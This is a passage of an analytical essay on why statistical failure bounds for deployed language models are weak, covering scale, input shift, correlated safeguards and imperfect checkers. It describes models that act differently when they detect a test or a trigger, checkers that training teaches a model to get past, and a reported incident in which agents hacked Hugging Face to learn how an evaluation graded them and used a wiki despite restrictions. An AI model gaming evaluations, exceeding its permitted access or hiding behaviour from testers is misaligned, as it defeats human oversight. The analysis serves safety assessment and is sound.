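1. The number of uses multiplied by ε is small.
2. The inputs that arrive in use resemble the inputs in D.
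3. People can recover from a single failure, and failures do not hit many users or safeguards at once.
4. The checker that defines a failure recognises the harm that matters.

A proof of the bound establishes none of these.

### Small probabilities and many uses

If a system fails with probability ε on each of N independent uses, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

which is close to 1 − e^(−Nε) when ε is small. If the company receives 1,000 tickets a day, or 365,000 a year, an ε of one in a million allows a 31% chance of at least one harmful reply in a year.

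Now suppose a supplier runs the same assistant for many companies and it writes a billion replies a day. The expected number of failures is at most Nε, or 1,000 a day. If the true rate is near the bound, a day without a failure is practically impossible. One reason Parulekar and Liu give for studying rare events is that large-scale use can make them certain to happen eventually.

A thousand slightly misleading replies a day may be tolerable, unlike a thousand leaked databases. For a severe harm, the supplier might want fewer than 0.01 expected failures a year, or one a century. The table gives the ε this requires and the number of failure-free trials needed to establish it at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

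| Uses per day | Failures per year if ε is one in a million | ε needed for 0.01 failures a year | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 1 million | 365 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 billion | 365,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

In every row, the trials amount to 300 years of use. To show that the expected number of failures in some period is at most m, a developer needs about 3/m times as many failure-free trials as the system will have uses in that period. If m is below 3, the developer needs more trials than the system will have uses. At one cent per trial, the company would pay about 1.1 million dollars and the supplier about 1.1 trillion dollars.

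Even then, a procedure that gives a false bound up to one time in twenty is a weak basis for accepting a risk of severe harm. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% takes about three times as many trials.

The estimation methods described earlier need far fewer samples, but Wu and Hilton could check their methods only on events with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or more. At a billion uses a day, a 10⁻⁹ event happens about once a day.

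### What aviation engineers concluded about testing

Aviation engineers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could never show that a program meets such a target.

One example is a program that processes ten inputs a second and must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. The program processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so the failure probability per input can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that only just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

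Engineers can also correct each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 10¹⁴ runs, or 340,000 years. Developers who retrain a language model on every failure their testers find have the same problem, because the rarest failures take longest to appear.

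A clean record in use is also weaker evidence than it seems. If someone initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible and then sees n uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, that the next n uses will also be clean. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons, not the record. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

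Testing can support a strong claim if a system runs rarely and engineers can test it quickly. A program that runs once a day for ten years has 3,650 uses. Showing that its chance of failing in that time is at most 1% takes about 1.1 million trials without a failure, or 30 hours at ten trials a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge this exception but set it aside because flight controls don't fit it. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

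Each trial's output must also be judged correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the output. Only an automatic checker could judge a billion free-text replies, so the result depends on which errors that checker detects.

### Inputs that differ from the assumed ones

An average-case bound applies to D, but the tickets that arrive after release follow some other distribution D′. If no ticket is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D, the failure probability in use is

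Σ D′(x)q(x) ≤ c · Σ D(x)q(x) ≤ c · ε,

where q(x) is again the probability of failure on ticket x. This is the ratio bound from the previous section, with inputs in place of outputs. If a faulty update makes complaints about invoices three times as common and no other ticket becomes more common, c is 3 and the bound rises from one in a million to three in a million.

If there is no such limit c, nothing follows. A ticket that has probability zero under D adds nothing to the average, so the assistant could fail on it every time without affecting ε. Suppose that most tickets obey the limit but a share η of them are of kinds that D leaves out. The best available bound is then about

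c · ε + η,

because all the tickets of the new kinds might fail. If one ticket in 10,000 is of a new kind, the bound cannot be below one in 10,000, however small ε is. A supplier who wants to rely on an ε of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ would therefore have to know that new kinds of input make up no more than a few in every 10¹⁴. No record of past traffic could show this.

New kinds of input appear without anyone intending harm, such as when the company adds a service, a database migration fills the logs with unfamiliar errors, or customers learn which phrasings get quick replies. Attackers also look for new inputs deliberately. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that users who search for harmful behaviour may put more resources into it than the developer's testers did.

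A developer can prepare for some changes by testing on a mixture. If D gives equal weight to 100 scenarios, no ticket is more than 100 times as likely under any one scenario as under D, so a bound of ε on the mixture implies a bound of 100ε on each scenario. The 100ε bound also holds for any other blend of these scenarios. ARC suggests two ways to widen D. One is to add noise to the training inputs, though many of the resulting inputs may be unrealistic. The other is to treat the testers' method of producing attacks, including AI systems that rewrite ordinary inputs, as a distribution, and to estimate the probability that it ever produces a failure. Both cover more inputs than past traffic does, but neither covers attacks that it could not generate.

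A per-input guarantee would avoid the problem, but for free-text replies it is much harder to get.

### Systems that choose their moment

The gap between D and D′ is most dangerous when the system responds to it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that works out the current year from every input. It behaves as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

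Testers could change the dates in the newspaper articles they show the model, but they do not know what the news in 2032 will be, and a capable model would probably notice that the details do not fit together. Hilton suggests randomising the details that nobody can know, such as the president's name, so that at least a few combinations convince the model. These might be far too rare to appear in a sample, so Hilton wants methods that estimate small probabilities from the model's internal structure.

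An audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs should be representative of the probability on adversarial ones. Hilton replied that any form of adversarial training has this problem, because people have to think of plausible situations to train against. That is true, but the developer still has no bound for situations that nobody thought of.

A model might also fail only after an event that testers cannot produce, like the valid signature in the backdoored loan network. Once the event occurs, the model could fail on every use, and no number of clean tests would reveal this beforehand.

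ARC argues that a deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. That doesn't help here either, because a test without the event contains nothing the model could mistake for one. Test recognition is also a practical concern, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

An enforced restriction does not have this weakness. If the assistant can only choose a row from a table of twelve commands, it will still be limited to those twelve in 2032, as long as the trusted base still works.

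### Failures that people can and cannot undo

Multiplying ε by the number of uses makes sense if each failure does about the same harm and leaves the system unchanged. Misreading a log is one such failure. The engineer sees that the fault persists, reads the log again, and loses ten minutes.

Code execution is different because the injected program can change the system itself. It might install itself permanently, create a new account for the attacker, or rewrite the software that limits the assistant. From then on, ε no longer describes the system the company is running.

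If the failure probability is exactly one in a million per ticket and each failure affects only its own ticket, the company can expect 0.37 affected tickets among the 365,000 it handles in a year. If the first failure instead gives an attacker lasting control and nobody notices, every later ticket goes through a compromised system. The expected number of affected tickets is then the sum, over all tickets, of the probability that a failure has already occurred, which is about 59,000. For N tickets and a failure probability of ε, this sum is about εN²/2 when Nε is small, so doubling the number of tickets roughly quadruples the number affected.

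If the engineers always detect the intrusion within a day and restore a clean copy, the expected total falls to at most about 365. Monitoring and backups can therefore improve safety more than making ε ten times smaller, but they can't undo the theft once an attacker has copied a customer database.

ARC calls behaviour "catastrophic" only if it must never occur. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic, whereas destroying all life on Earth would be. Anthropic's report similarly makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. For an irreversible harm, the probability of even one failure over the lifetime of the system and all its copies matters, rather than the failure rate per use.

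### Failures that happen together

The same average failure rate can describe very different risks. Suppose each of the supplier's billion daily replies has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If failures are independent, about 1,000 replies go wrong every day, scattered among the customers, and the supplier can hire staff to deal with them. If instead all the replies on a given day succeed or fail together, then about once every 2,700 years on average, a billion replies fail on one day, which no support team can plan for.

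Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input or event that makes one copy fail may well affect the others. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. If each of 100 agents had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing this, the probability of all of them doing it would have been 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the agents plainly did not fail independently. One copy's behaviour can also affect the rest if they communicate, as agents did in another case by using an old wiki despite restrictions.

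Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the company adds a second model that reviews the assistant's replies, and each of the two fails on one ticket in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one ticket in a million. Without independence, the two rates guarantee only that both fail on at most one ticket in 1,000. If half of each model's failures come from the same confusing tickets, both fail on at least one ticket in 2,000, which is 500 times the independent figure. An attacker who can try many tickets will look for ones that get past both models.

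Butler and Finelli examined the same problem in flight software, where separate teams write several versions of a program and a voting mechanism overrules a version that disagrees with the others. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run a second, this comes to about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be from zero to about 1%.

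Engineers can expect hardware components to fail almost independently, since they can give each one its own power supply and shield it from the others. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

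Tests can refute the assumption that versions fail independently, but can hardly confirm it for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a joint failure would occur only once in billions of hours. If joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none, and engineers who assumed independence would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

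There is even less reason to expect AI safeguards to fail independently, because developers often train them on overlapping data and sometimes make a reviewing model from the same base model as the one it reviews. Using different kinds of safeguard helps, because a ticket that causes a language model to make a mistake has no obvious way to affect a table of permitted commands. If one layer has a worst-case guarantee against a particular harm, its failure rate for that harm is zero, so the joint rate is zero whether or not the layers fail independently.

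### Harms that the checker misses

Every bound on "failure" is a bound on what the checker flags. Let h be the true probability of a harmful reply, and let m be the share of harmful replies that the checker misses. The checker flags harmful replies with probability h(1 − m), which is at most ε, so

h ≤ ε/(1 − m).

A checker that misses half of all harmful replies only doubles the bound. One that misses 99% makes it 100 times larger, and one that misses all of them provides no bound.

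Finding m is difficult. Engineers can write 1,000 misleading replies and count how many the checker catches, but the result applies only to the kinds of reply they thought of. If the assistant misleads people in other ways, m could be much higher.

Training makes this worse if developers use the same checker to train the model and to measure it. Suppose 100 replies in a million are harmful and the checker misses one of them, so m is 1%. Developers then train the model until the checker flags nothing. If training removes only the flagged replies, one harmful reply in a million remains, and the checker misses it. The measured failure rate is now zero, but m has risen to 100%, so the formula gives no bound. The model may also have learned new harmful replies that get past the checker, in which case h could be higher than before.

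ARC's default plan for a better checker is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's suggestions. To make up for its weakness, the checker could have more time to think, question the stronger system about each part of a suggestion and look for inconsistencies, run its own experiments, and flag any part it does not understand. For the operations assistant, the checker might run a proposed fix on a copy of the billing service before an engineer sees it. This would catch many bad fixes, but not one that does its damage a month later.

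ARC also warns that filtering could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback, for example if the checker blocked the only action that could stop a spreading outage.

For a formal specification, such as the list of twelve services, a checker can be exact, and m is then zero.

### Where a weak guarantee is enough

Most free-text uses of a language model will not satisfy all four premises for a severe harm. But developers release models anyway, so a weak guarantee can fairly be compared with the evidence they use now. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of that evidence for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not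 because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over a few months. A bound with explicit assumptions would improve on this even if some of them were doubtful, because people could at least debate each assumption separately.

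When failures do little harm and can be reversed, a modest bound may be enough. Showing at 95% confidence that the assistant misreads at most one log in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, or about a month of tickets. At that error rate, the company would lose at most about six hours of an engineer's time in a year. A change in the tickets might double or triple the loss, but the engineers would notice and could go back to reading the logs themselves.

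Weak bounds are also useful for comparing models. Suppose the company tests two assistants on the same 30,000 tickets, and the first fails 30 times and the second three times. The 95% intervals are about 7 to 14 failures per 10,000 tickets for the first and 0.2 to 3 for the second, so the second is clearly better on those tickets. The company can prefer the second without knowing its failure rate in use, as long as the ranking is the same under D′ as under D. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but a model could rank first in the test only because it behaves better when it detects one.

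During training, developers can use an estimate to choose between versions of a model, as Hilton proposes, or to decide where to look for problems. Parulekar and Liu point out that underestimates miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and can misdirect auditors. Either error is less serious during training than when deciding whether to release the model, because developers can still find the mistake later. They should keep at least one checker out of training so that the final measurement doesn't rely on one the model has learned to satisfy.

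A weak guarantee can also be one of several safeguards. For the operations assistant, the action interface provably rules out code execution, and a rule in the same software limits each service to one restart an hour. The company then needs a statistical bound only for needless restarts within that limit. If tickets change or an attacker finds a phrase that always triggers a restart, the bound fails, but the harm is still limited to one restart of each service an hour until an engineer intervenes.
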